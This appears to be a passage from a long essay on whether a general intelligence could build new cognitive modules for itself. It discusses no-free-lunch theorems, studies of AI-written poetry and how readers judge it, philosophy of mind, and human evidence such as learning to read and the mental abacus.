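A machine that can find some programs more easily than others has an inductive bias. Some critics of universality think this bias is the real obstacle. Their best-known evidence is the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. The version for learning shows that if every possible way of assigning answers to cases is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen.

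Suppose a learner sorts things into two classes using three yes-or-no features. There are eight combinations of features, and the learner has seen the right answers for five of them. The other three could have any of 2³ = 8 patterns of answers. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets all three right for one pattern, two right for three patterns, one right for three patterns and none right for the last. If the patterns are equally likely, it averages 1.5 out of 3, the same as tossing a coin.

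Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates the result with two scientists who have the same collection of learning methods. Both test each method on data held back from training, but one then uses the method that does best and the other uses the method that does worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the second scientist does just as well as the first. A mind that tests its modules and keeps the ones that pass is doing what the first scientist does. Nobody seriously doubts that this is a good policy, but Wolpert points out that it relies on an assumption about the world that is surprisingly hard to write down.

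Hall describes how people use considerations like these to argue against universality. Any learner needs an inductive bias, and a faster, more effective learner needs a stronger one, which makes it less general. Therefore any learner good enough to be useful has limited generality, and a universal one is impossible.

The usual reply is that the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint, explains when the search version of the theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems. All search methods do equally well on average only if shuffling the scores of the possible solutions always gives another problem in the set. A set of maps of real mountains fails this test, because shuffling the heights produces a jumble of spikes that doesn't look like a mountain range. Igel and Toussaint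 think that most problems people care about fail it too.

Wolpert accepts that the world isn't uniform, but says that this alone is no reason to prefer any particular method, because different structures suit learners with different biases. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks do have a bias that suits the world, since real data mostly have short descriptions and the networks prefer patterns with short descriptions. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks performed well even though the data had no spatial structure. In another, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, preferred simple sequences.

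This is good evidence that one learner can be useful in many unrelated fields, and it makes the no-free-lunch theorems a poor argument for permanent specialisation. It doesn't establish effective universality. The datasets come from problems that people noticed and thought worth recording, so they may have more in common with one another than with the problems people have missed. Doing well on a table of flights is also much easier than acquiring every ability some feasible system could have. A preference for simple patterns doesn't guarantee that a learner can use them, either. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out many algorithms that are short to write down but take longer to run.

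### Learners that change their own bias

Another problem with the argument from bias is that a learner can prefer some explanations without ruling out the rest. Suppose it gives one hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−10) and another, which is correct, a weight of 2^(−40). If each observation is twice as likely under the correct hypothesis as under the other, their weights are equal after 30 observations. After 40, the correct hypothesis is ahead by a factor of about a thousand, so the bias has delayed the learner without limiting what it can eventually learn.

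Goldblum and colleagues recommend biases of this kind and show that they work in practice. They fitted curves to data using complicated formulas, with a penalty that grew as the formula used more complicated terms. The penalised formula did about as well as a simple one when there were few data points, and about as well as a complicated one when there were many. A learner can therefore be flexible and still learn well from small amounts of data, which the argument from bias makes sound impossible.

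They also think that software could choose the learning method itself. If it tests 100 million methods on 20,000 examples and picks the best, there is a more than 99 per cent probability that the winner's true accuracy will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. For all 2^100 methods that have 100-bit descriptions, the same calculation gives a gap of about 6 points. The data needed to choose reliably grows with the number of bits, but each extra bit doubles the number of tests. A learner replacing its own bias might therefore have plenty of data to judge the alternatives but be unable to test them all.

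A learner that changes its bias still has one. In Wolpert's example, each scientist's rule for choosing among methods is itself a learning method, so the theorem applies to it too. A mind that revises its own assumptions also does so by some rule, and that rule favours some revisions over others. But the theorem compares averages over all possible worlds, and a mind needs to succeed only in the actual one. If problems in this world resemble one another, the mind can learn a good bias for new problems from earlier ones. The starting bias then matters less and less for familiar kinds of problem, though it may matter as much as it did at the beginning for an ability that has little in common with anything the mind has done before.

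Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version will score higher on a formal measure of success. Hein and Condat's *Can Machines Design?* extends the idea to a machine that designs things such as spacecraft and poems. One part of the machine produces designs according to a set of rules. A second part searches for a proof that different rules would lead to a higher score, and switches to them when it finds one. The second part can also change the order of the design steps, the way it searches for proofs, and even the score.

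Hein and Condat proposed a framework but had not built it, and it has the main drawbacks of Hutter's algorithm. Useful proofs may be far too long to find, and a change can be an improvement even if no one can prove it. The machine also needs a formal score to begin with. For engineering, Hein and Condat suggest getting this score from virtual tests or prototypes. For poetry, someone would first have to give the machine a way to judge which of two poems is better.

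## Poetry as a test case: finding, building and judging a missing ability

Before a system can compare two poems, it has to notice that it lacks poetic ability and work out what that ability consists of. It also has to gather material, build a module, judge whether the module works and connect it to the rest of its mind. Steps 3 and 4 of the module-building argument assume that a generally intelligent system can do all of this.

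Suppose the system is a capable engineer that has read manuals, news reports and scientific papers but no poems. Its chances of building the ability to write poetry depend a good deal on whether it has poets and readers to learn from.

### Noticing the gap

A mind may lack an ability because it lacks the concepts the ability requires. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thinks humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He argues that if people had the full explanation, they would understand how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, and so would grasp what those experiences are like, which he thinks they can't do. Someone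 could reply that a theory might explain the bat's experiences without conveying what they are like.

Even if McGinn is wrong about consciousness, his definition describes a possibility that Deutsch didn't address in his answer to Rees. There could be a natural property that humans can't grasp but a mind with different concepts might.

*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) uses "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that built-in constraints limit which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. McGinn expects such limits because every mind works by some principles, and nothing guarantees that those principles are enough for every problem. But people have been wrong about where the limits are. John Locke thought that a true science of matter would always be beyond humans, and McGinn accepts that physics seems to have refuted him.

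McGinn defines closure relative to the ways of forming concepts that a mind already has. A module-builder could change these, and might then grasp a property that it was closed to before, so closure alone doesn't refute the module-building argument. But the builder has to choose the right change without understanding what the change is for. Without guidance, it has to search blindly, and each extra bit doubles the length of the search.

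A mind can also notice a question without being able to answer it. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, but it might still suspect that the behaviour of matter needs explaining. The engineering system could be in a similar position with poetry. If it tries to predict what people do, it will find that they memorise certain short texts that contain hardly any useful information, read them aloud at funerals and sometimes cry. It will keep failing to predict how people respond to these texts, and can use those failures to locate the ability it is missing.

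It could then borrow the concept of a poem from people who have it. A person born blind can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to green. McGinn says this person can't grasp the experience of seeing red. But the person could build a device that measures wavelengths and announces colours, and could check it against what sighted people say. Most people use some concepts this way, as when they talk about elms and beeches but rely on others to tell the trees apart. One reply to Fodor is that people's inborn concepts need not limit what they can think about if they can acquire concepts by deferring to experts and instruments.

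If nobody had ever written a poem, though, the system would have no puzzling texts to find and nobody to defer to. It would have to come up with the idea of arranging words for their sound and associations, try this on people and see how they reacted. Humans must have done something like this, but unlike the system, the earliest poets could hear the effect of a line for themselves.

### What the system needs to acquire

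Poetic ability could mean writing poems that readers value, understanding poems, or having the experiences that poems express. A person can have one of these without the others. Many good readers of poetry can't write a good poem, and a professional poet can write a moving elegy for a stranger without feeling grief.

The example requires only that the system learn to write poems that readers value. The general conclusion, that no ability stays out of reach, also requires it to understand poems, because people can do that. Grief, however, is a state rather than something people do well or badly, so a system that never feels it doesn't clearly lack an ability. Such experiences would matter to the argument if nobody could write or understand poems without them. They may matter somewhat for understanding, since McGinn's blind man could explain what the red in a poem about a sunset stands for,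 and predict which lines readers will like, without knowing what those readers are picturing.

In *Poller* (2026), five poets scored a language model's readings of their own poems. The model scored over 76 in eight dimensions, where 100 meant it had understood that aspect of the poem completely correctly. This is decent evidence that it could recover much of what the poets meant, although five people is a small panel and a poem can mean things its author never intended.

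The system also needs a specification of what makes a poem good. Part of this is easy to write, since a program can count lines and syllables and check rhymes. But a poem can pass all these checks and still be worthless. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, examined 50 poems that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the styles of ten famous poets. One of them just copied Chaucer. Of the other 49, all but two were in iambic or trochaic metre, where stressed and unstressed syllables alternate, and all but six used the same few simple rhyme schemes. Even the imitations of Walt Whitman rhymed, although Whitman is famous for free verse. Davis couldn't find an original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase in the collection, with one arguable exception.

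### Gathering material and building the module

A system that already knows a language may not need many poems. James Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists a 2021 Slovak poetry collection by Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák, who trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited the poems it generated. The book won a prize for the year's best original Slovak poetry.

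Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, taught GPT-4 to write poetry without retraining it, through a seven-month workshop like those for human poets. In each session they introduced a principle of poetry, asked for drafts, criticised them and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the principle for use in later sessions. These summaries were in effect a text module that GPT-4 could read before writing. The model developed a consistent style in Hebrew free verse, and a commercial publisher released a book of its poems.

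The workshop's instruction and criticism failed to teach GPT-4 consistent rhyme and metre. Tohar and colleagues think this was probably because language models choose one word at a time, while a rhyme requires planning. But ChatGPT-3.5 also chooses one word at a time, and it rhymed almost all of its English poetry. Hebrew spelling leaves out most vowels, so a model that has learned Hebrew only from text may have had little chance to learn which words rhyme. Other researchers have trained models specifically to rhyme, which changes the model itself instead of its instructions.

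None of these models designed its own poetic ability. Language models learn from human writing, which includes poems, criticism and readers' remarks about poems they love. In the Hebrew workshop, people decided what GPT-4 needed to learn and judged its drafts. In the Slovak project, people chose the training texts and picked the best results. These projects support step 1 by showing that people can build a machine that writes poems, but they don't show that a machine could have done the people's work. AI agents can now train other models, so they could probably do some of that work.

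A more direct test would be to remove every poem and every discussion of poetry from a model's training text and see whether the model could develop poetry from the rest. This would be hard to do properly, because hymns, advertising slogans and proverbs also contain rhyme and metre.

### Judging without taste

Poetry has no formal test of whether a poem is good, so the builder of a poetry module has to rely on someone's taste. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results, even if nobody involved understands chess. A proof checker can likewise confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, even if nobody involved knows why the theorem matters.

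This would be a smaller problem if the system could already recognise good poems. It could write a hundred drafts and keep the best, as many human writers do. A system that can't recognise good poems can judge a module in three ways. It can measure how well the module imitates existing poems, ask readers to rate the module's poems, or criticise the poems itself using standards it has picked up.

Imitation is the easiest of these, and it relies indirectly on other people's taste, because publishers and readers have already decided which poems to keep. The usual method is to score a module by how much probability it gives to each next word in real poems. But a module can score very well by memorising poems. One Chaucer imitation by ChatGPT-3.5 was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of its imitations of Emily Dickinson began with a whole stanza by Dickinson.

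The score also can't separate originality from nonsense. Suppose a module gives a cliché a probability of one in ten and a fresh image a probability of one in a million. The fresh image is then about 17 bits less likely than the cliché. A meaningless phrase with the same probability as the fresh image gets the same score, so the builder can't tell from the score whether the module has become more inventive or has broken down.

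Self-criticism could in principle do better, but a critic may have the same gaps as the writer. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) asked six open language models to write about 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, which had strict rules for rhyme and tone. Each model then scored poems by all six from 1 to 5, and every model's overall score was above 3. Experts in classical Chinese literature also scored 150 poems by the three models that the others had rated highest. The models greatly overrated poems that resembled Tang poetry statistically but broke its rules.

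All six models also failed to associate willows with sadness, a standard association in Chinese poetry because the word for "willow" sounds like the word for "stay". A model that doesn't make this connection when writing a poem probably won't notice its absence when judging one.

Adding more critics helps only if they make different mistakes. If six critics each misjudge 20 per cent of poems independently, at least four will be wrong about the same poem less than 2 per cent of the time. If they have all learned the same mistakes, the figure is 20 per cent. However, the models in this study were small, and better models may be better critics. Only one expert scored each poem, so some of the disagreement may have come from individual experts' tastes.

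A system could also try to improve its standards. Hein and Condat suggest that their self-modifying design machine could use a measure of originality to choose between ways of designing. For poetry, this measure would have the same problem as before, because a string of random words is highly original.

### Lay readers

Readers at least have their own taste. The best-known experiments on their reactions to AI poems are by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), who used the poems that Davis later examined. Smithsonian magazine reports that in the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five by ChatGPT-3.5 in the same poet's style, and guessed who had written each one. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm, and tended to prefer the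 AI poems.

Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Participants in the first experiment complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense. About nine in ten participants read poetry a few times a year at most. Davis accepts this explanation but disputes that the poems were indistinguishable. A simple rule based on rhyme scheme and stanza form correctly classifies about 88 per cent of each group, so readers could have told them apart if they had known what to look for.

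Ratings of poetry were already unreliable in the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards asked students to comment on thirteen poems without telling them who wrote them. The students praised some sentimental verse and scorned poems by John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins.

Readers' ratings also depend on who they think wrote a poem. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 230 people in Porter and Machery's second experiment, who had rated each poem before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-point rise in the percentage of people who thought a human had written the poem. This held for both AI and human poems. Other participants had read the poems with a statement about the author. The statement affected their ratings about as much as the gap in ratings between poems that people believed were human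 and poems they believed were AI.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer two explanations, and both may be correct. People may treat their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a human wrote it, or they may enjoy a poem more when they already believe a human wrote it. If the second explanation is right, a module-builder can't judge a poem's quality from its ratings alone, because the same poem might get a lower score once readers learn that a human didn't write it.

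A later model produced similar results in a language with much less training text. For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the beginnings of 16 Czech poems and asked it to write another stanza for each. Some of the poems were contemporary free verse, and others were nonsense poems full of invented words. The experimenters used the AI stanzas unedited, alongside stanzas by the human poets. The 126 participants, most of whom rarely or never read poetry, correctly identified whether a stanza was by a human or an AI 45.8 per cent of the time. On average they rated the AI stanzas at least as highly as the human ones, but they gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed were by an AI. Those who knew more about poetry were no better at guessing.

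### Expert readers

Training in literature doesn't always help readers to identify AI poems. Tohar and colleagues gave each of 50 humanities students and graduates three Hebrew poems by GPT-4 and three by established poets. The readers labelled 54 per cent of the human poems and 52 per cent of the AI poems as human. The experimenters had chosen the AI poems from a larger set to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry identified the source correctly only 44.69 per cent of the time. Three quarters of the poems were by AI, so they would have scored 75 per cent by answering "AI" every time.

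These experiments show that readers often can't identify the author, but not that the poems are equally good, since a dull AI poem and a dull human poem may be impossible to tell apart. Experts do prefer human writing in some direct comparisons, at least when the AI has had no special preparation. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) reports a test in which five people who had majored in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set had one poem by a human, one by GPT-5.2 with an ordinary prompt and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance about form. A poem got two points for coming first and one for coming second, so each type could score at most 80. The human poems averaged 48.8, the guided AI poems 45.0 and the ordinary AI poems 26.2. The difference between the human and guided poems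 was not statistically significant.

The most informative experiment used prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained in leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Readers then saw pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They picked the passage closer to the author's style and the one that was better written. The readers were 28 experts with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers.

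In one version of the experiment, the models received only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of each author. The study reports odds ratios, which convert to roughly these percentages of choices in favour of the AI:

| Readers | Style, prompted | Quality, prompted | Style, fine-tuned | Quality, fine-tuned |
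|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Experts clearly preferred the human passages when the researchers only prompted the model, but slightly preferred the AI's passages after the researchers fine-tuned it. The prompted passages contained more clichés and other features typical of AI writing. Fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81. The amount the author had written made little difference to the results.

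This is strong evidence that specialised training can cheaply close a gap that instructions leave open. But the model had the works of great authors to imitate, and writing 450 words in the style of Han Kang is much easier than developing a style that other people will want to imitate. The results are also for prose and may not carry over to poetry.

### Which readers to trust

The general readers already preferred the prompted AI's writing, so a system that relied on them would have passed its module and stopped too early by the experts' standards. Expert judges would have shown it that the module still needed work. The system therefore has to choose its judges before it can use their judgements, and it lacks the taste that would help it choose.

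A general intelligence could look for people who agree with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among experts and only 0.08 among general readers. Agreement can be higher when judges follow a detailed scoring guide. In *Shaer* (2026), three people scored how poetic Arabic poems were, ignoring metre and concentrating on meaning and literary quality, and their agreement reached 0.76 on a similar scale. However, three language models had already selected the poems, so the human judges never saw any good ones that the models had overlooked.

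The more readers tend to agree, the fewer of them the builder needs. Suppose one of two poems is better. If each reader picks it 60 per cent of the time, the builder needs about 65 readers for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. If each reader picks it 90 per cent of the time, three are enough. But people who share a prejudice will also agree with one another, as critics with the same training often do. A system without taste might find it hard to tell whether readers agree because one poem is better or because they share a prejudice.

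The system could ask people whose judgement of poetry they trust, just as it borrowed the concept of poetry from people. Students of literature do this too, and some eventually develop good enough taste to disagree with their teachers. A system might do the same if it had enough examples of experts' judgements and reasons. Borrowed taste would then be a reasonable way to start, but not for an ability that nobody has yet, because there would be no experts to borrow from.

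### A tool or an ability of its own

Even if the module works and readers love its poems, the system may not have learned to write poetry. It may just contain a program that does. The classic example of this problem is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows a book of rules for manipulating symbols, much as Turing's clerk works through an alien's physics. He receives questions in Chinese and sends out answers that read like a native speaker's. Searle argues that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't either.

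A common reply, as with the clerk, is that the whole system understands even if the man doesn't. Likewise, the engineer and its poetry module together might write and understand poems even if the engineer can't alone. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply say his brain would then be running a second mind, which understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

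Searle's example is about understanding. The man in it produces good answers, so the example doesn't rule out a system with a poetry module writing good poems. If Searle is right, his argument doesn't undermine step 4 for writing poems, but the step may fail for understanding them.

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a different reason to draw the boundary widely. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and automatically trusting what it says.

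A built-in poetry module could meet these conditions, though a poet who takes commissions usually wouldn't. But the engineer might deliver a poem without understanding it, whereas Otto understands the address when he reads it.

Step 4 also risks becoming true by definition. If the system's boundary always expands to include whatever did the work, then a system with a telephone and enough money can do almost anything that people can do, which is hardly ever what people mean when they call a mind universal. A more useful test is whether the rest of the system benefits from the new ability. People who learn to write poetry may also choose better titles, notice when a sentence sounds wrong, or find a metaphor that helps them with a scientific problem. A module that only returns a poem on request doesn't help in these ways, because the engineer has to realise that a poetic idea would be useful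 before it can ask for one.

### Using everything the mind knows

A module in Fodor's strict sense can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. This is fine for seeing edges or recognising words, but a poet may need almost anything they know or remember. A poem about a father's death might depend on the smell of his car, a half-remembered psalm and a fact about how glaciers move. Such a module couldn't use any of these unless it already contained them.

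Fodor therefore thought that general reasoning isn't modular. Evolutionary psychologists see more of the mind as modular than Fodor did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). They face the problem of integration, which is to explain how a collection of specialized modules can use everything the mind knows.

Opening the module completely creates another problem. A mind that knows a million things can connect them in about 500 billion pairs, any of which might be the basis of a metaphor. A program that checked a million pairs a second would need about six days to check them all. It would need about 5,300 years to check every set of three at the same rate. Poets don't search like this, so something must bring a small number of promising connections to their attention.

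Peter Carruthers argues in *On Fodor's Problem* that nothing in principle prevents a modular mind from solving the problem. He suggests, among other things, that sentences of ordinary language combine what different modules produce. In a more detailed proposal, *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) suggest that people understand one another using something like a small programming language, with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". This language contains no facts about mazes or noughts and crosses. To predict a player's next move, the mind writes a short program in the language and brings in the rules of the game from outside. The module stays specialised, but it can work with any knowledge the rest of the mind provides.

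A poetry module could work in a similar way. It might contain knowledge of sound, rhythm and metaphor, and receive its subject matter from elsewhere. The mind would still have to choose what to provide, and the engineer's lack of taste would cause trouble again. Asked for a poem about a retiring colleague, the mind might send the module her job titles and promotion dates, but leave out that she always watered everyone else's plants.

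Language models partly avoid this problem, because the same network that writes poems also contains knowledge of glaciers and psalms. A fine-tuned copy keeps much of that knowledge. But if the engineer trained such a copy as a module, it would lack whatever the engineer learned afterwards unless the engineer passed it on.

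## Evidence from humans: abilities acquired after birth and their limits

An engineer that adds a poetry module to itself has to connect it to everything else it knows. People do something similar when they learn to read. Nobody is born with a component for recognising written words, but most adults have one, and it lets them learn from print almost anything they could learn by listening. Humans are the usual example of general intelligence, so it matters how they acquire such components and whether they could acquire any others they wanted.

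### Reading

In people who can read, a small patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds more strongly to writing than to other things they see. It lies in about the same place in readers of every script, and damage to this part of the brain can destroy only the ability to read. Fernandes and Kolinsky (2015), in *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, describe a patient from 1892 who could no longer read but could still write. The area resembles one of Fodor's modules, except that it isn't inborn. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and literacy became widespread in the past few hundred, so evolution can't have produced a brain region for reading.

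The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this by "neuronal recycling", in which a new skill takes over a circuit that already does a similar job, such as recognising faces or objects. The circuit may then do the older job less well. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) tested this in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* by scanning 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil. Ten of them couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children.

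The word area responded more strongly to letters the better people could read. The response was already much stronger in people who had learned as adults than in people who couldn't read, and it levelled off as reading skill increased further. In readers, written sentences also activated nearly all of the left-hemisphere network for spoken language, so the new component was well connected. Reading also seemed to change how people heard speech. One region that handles speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in good readers as in people who couldn't read.

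Reading competed with other visual responses, as predicted, but only slightly. Readers had weaker responses to faces around the word area, mostly if they had gone to school as children, but their strongest responses to faces didn't change. Later studies found even less competition. *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compared adults in India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate, and found that reading didn't reduce the extent of their responses to other things. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019), one of the researchers described the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours.

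People who can read also differ from people who can't in schooling, income and much else. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by randomly assigning five-year-olds to two weeks of lessons, 30 hours in total, in either letters or spoken language. The two kinds of lesson changed the future word area in different ways. Among the children who learned letters, those whose response to words grew more also tended to respond more to faces, the opposite of what we would expect if words and faces competed for cortex. But two weeks weren't enough to make the area prefer words. Another study, which followed children through primary school, found that words did take over some cortex that had preferred pictures of limbs.

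It remains unclear how much the brain loses by learning to read, but the loss is apparently small. This is encouraging for module-building, because LeCun and his co-authors expect a single network to get worse at some tasks as it learns others.

Reading depends on the brain already having suitable circuits to reuse. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, argue that the word area is located where it is because that part of the cortex is already connected to language areas, as people need it to be to name objects and match lip movements to speech sounds. Reusing a circuit can also cause problems. The visual system treats a shape and its mirror image as the same thing, which works well for recognizing cups and tigers but not for telling *b* from *d*. Writing systems have also had to suit their readers, since a script that nobody could learn would have died out. Reading therefore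 shows that brains can add a module that fits what they already have, but not that they can add arbitrary modules.

### Mental abacus

An abacus represents a number by the positions of beads in columns for ones, tens, hundreds and so on. In several Asian countries, children practise on a real abacus and then learn to calculate by moving the beads of an imagined one. Experts can do this very quickly, even while talking. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, by Michael Frank and David Barner, suggests that users store the image in visual memory as a series of separate columns.

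Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested whether ordinary children could learn the technique. They followed 204 pupils for three years at a charitable school in Vadodara, India. Half, chosen at random, had three hours of abacus lessons a week, and the rest had three extra hours of ordinary mathematics. By the end, the abacus group was 0.6 standard deviations ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test, which puts its average pupil ahead of about 73 per cent of the other group. The advantage was smaller on two standardised tests, at 0.24 and 0.13 standard deviations.

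The training didn't improve the children's working memory or other basic abilities, and the technique worked better for children who already had good spatial memory. Similarly, *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* describes three national champions in mental calculation who could remember far more digits than other people, but no more letters or names of fruit. The mental abacus seems to be a new combination of existing abilities, much as Hanson's toolbox theory would predict, and it works less well for people in whom those abilities are weaker.

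### Who designed these abilities

When a child learns to read, the teacher supplies letters, exercises and corrections, and the child's brain forms a word area that neither of them designed. Other people worked out the script and the lessons over many generations. Most people therefore resemble Turing's child machine more than they resemble a system that builds its own modules.

Individuals sometimes contribute much more. In the early nineteenth century Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read any language, noticed that white settlers communicated through marks on paper. He tried inventing a sign for each Cherokee word, but gave up because he needed too many. He then divided the language into syllables, which needed only about 85 signs. The project took around twelve years. Sequoyah noticed a missing ability, designed a way to acquire it and learned to read. He also had a good evaluation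 signal, since he could write a message and check whether his daughter read it back correctly. But he borrowed the idea of writing from the settlers, and he relied on his brain to build the machinery for reading his signs.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks culture has given the human mind much more than the ability to read. She distinguishes "grist", what people think about and do, from the "mills", the mental mechanisms that process it. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) argues that cultural evolution produced some distinctively human mills, including language, imitation and mindreading (the ability to work out what other people think and want). If she is right, children learn these "cognitive gadgets" from the people around them, as they learn to read. A small, isolated group of survivors might lose the mills as well as the grist, according to a passage from her book in VoxEU's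 *Cognitive engineers, not choice architects*.

The main dispute is over how similar mindreading is to reading. Heyes and Chris Frith compared the two in 2014, and Strickland and Jacob reject the comparison in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*. Many societies have had no writing, but nobody has found one whose members don't attribute thoughts to each other. Some experiments also suggest that infants track other people's beliefs before they can talk, although other researchers have had trouble repeating them. In *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, Morin objects to Heyes's view that the gadgets spread because groups that had them did better than groups that didn't. Literacy didn't spread that way, and Morin asks why mindreading should have.

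Even if Heyes is right, her theory gives little support to step 2 of the module-building argument. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, Heyes (2019) says that deliberate design has contributed more to tools and methods than to mental mechanisms, which have mostly come from a process more like natural selection. A culture can therefore give its members new modules without anyone understanding how the modules work, but such a process might never produce a particular module that somebody wants.

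### How modules develop

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) that modules are largely a product of development. Babies start with slight preferences, such as paying attention to faces, and with circuits that suit some kinds of input a little better than others. These circuits gradually specialise through experience. She also thought that children rework what they have learned into forms that the rest of the mind can use. A child who has just learned a piano piece may only be able to play it from the beginning, but can later start in the middle or make up variations. A poetry module would need a similar process to be useful for anything besides writing poems.

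Critics reply that some specialisation seems to be present from birth. In 2000, Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy called Adam, who had suffered brain damage when he was one day old. At 16 he still couldn't recognise faces, though he was much better with objects. If any available cortex could learn to recognise faces, another area should have had time to take over. The damage might have destroyed all the cortex capable of recognising faces, but that would still mean only certain areas can do it. Karmiloff-Smith's theory is also too vague about how the reworking happens for an engineer to build a system that does it.

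Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby go further than these critics and think the mind has many inborn programs, each for a problem that human ancestors faced. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defends nearly the opposite view, that people are born with a general learning system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learn nearly everything else. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who, according to Kvalsund and Lepperød, saw the cortex as one kind of small column of neurons repeated many times, with each column's job depending on its inputs. Researchers still dispute how similar the columns are.

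The best-known evidence for a general learner comes from ferrets. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported that after surgeons redirected nerve fibres from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing, it developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. The animals could use it to see, though less well than normal. Some blind people have also learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they use "visual" cortex to do it. So people have acquired a crude version of the bat's ability with their own brains, as well as by building sonar.

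These experiments show that a brain region can take on a function other than its usual one. But vision and hearing both involve finding patterns in signals from neighbouring receptors, so a circuit that suits both might not suit every task. The redirected fibres also kept roughly their original order, so the ferrets didn't face the problem of LeCun's shuffled optic nerve.

The word area is in a consistent location across people even though its function is learned. So although it is often argued that modules are inborn because brain regions with particular functions are in the same places in everyone, consistent location doesn't show that a function is inborn. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about one bit for every 17,000 connections. This is a common argument that genes can't hold enough information for inborn modules,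 but they could still fit because a short rule can specify a large structure.

Artificial neural networks can develop modules that nobody built into them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six language models. Pairs of tasks that use the same brain network in humans shared about 13 per cent of these neurons, compared with 3 per cent for other pairs. Disabling the neurons for one task cut accuracy by 26 percentage points on related tasks and 2.5 on unrelated ones. However, the models learned from text written by people, whose brains have similar divisions.

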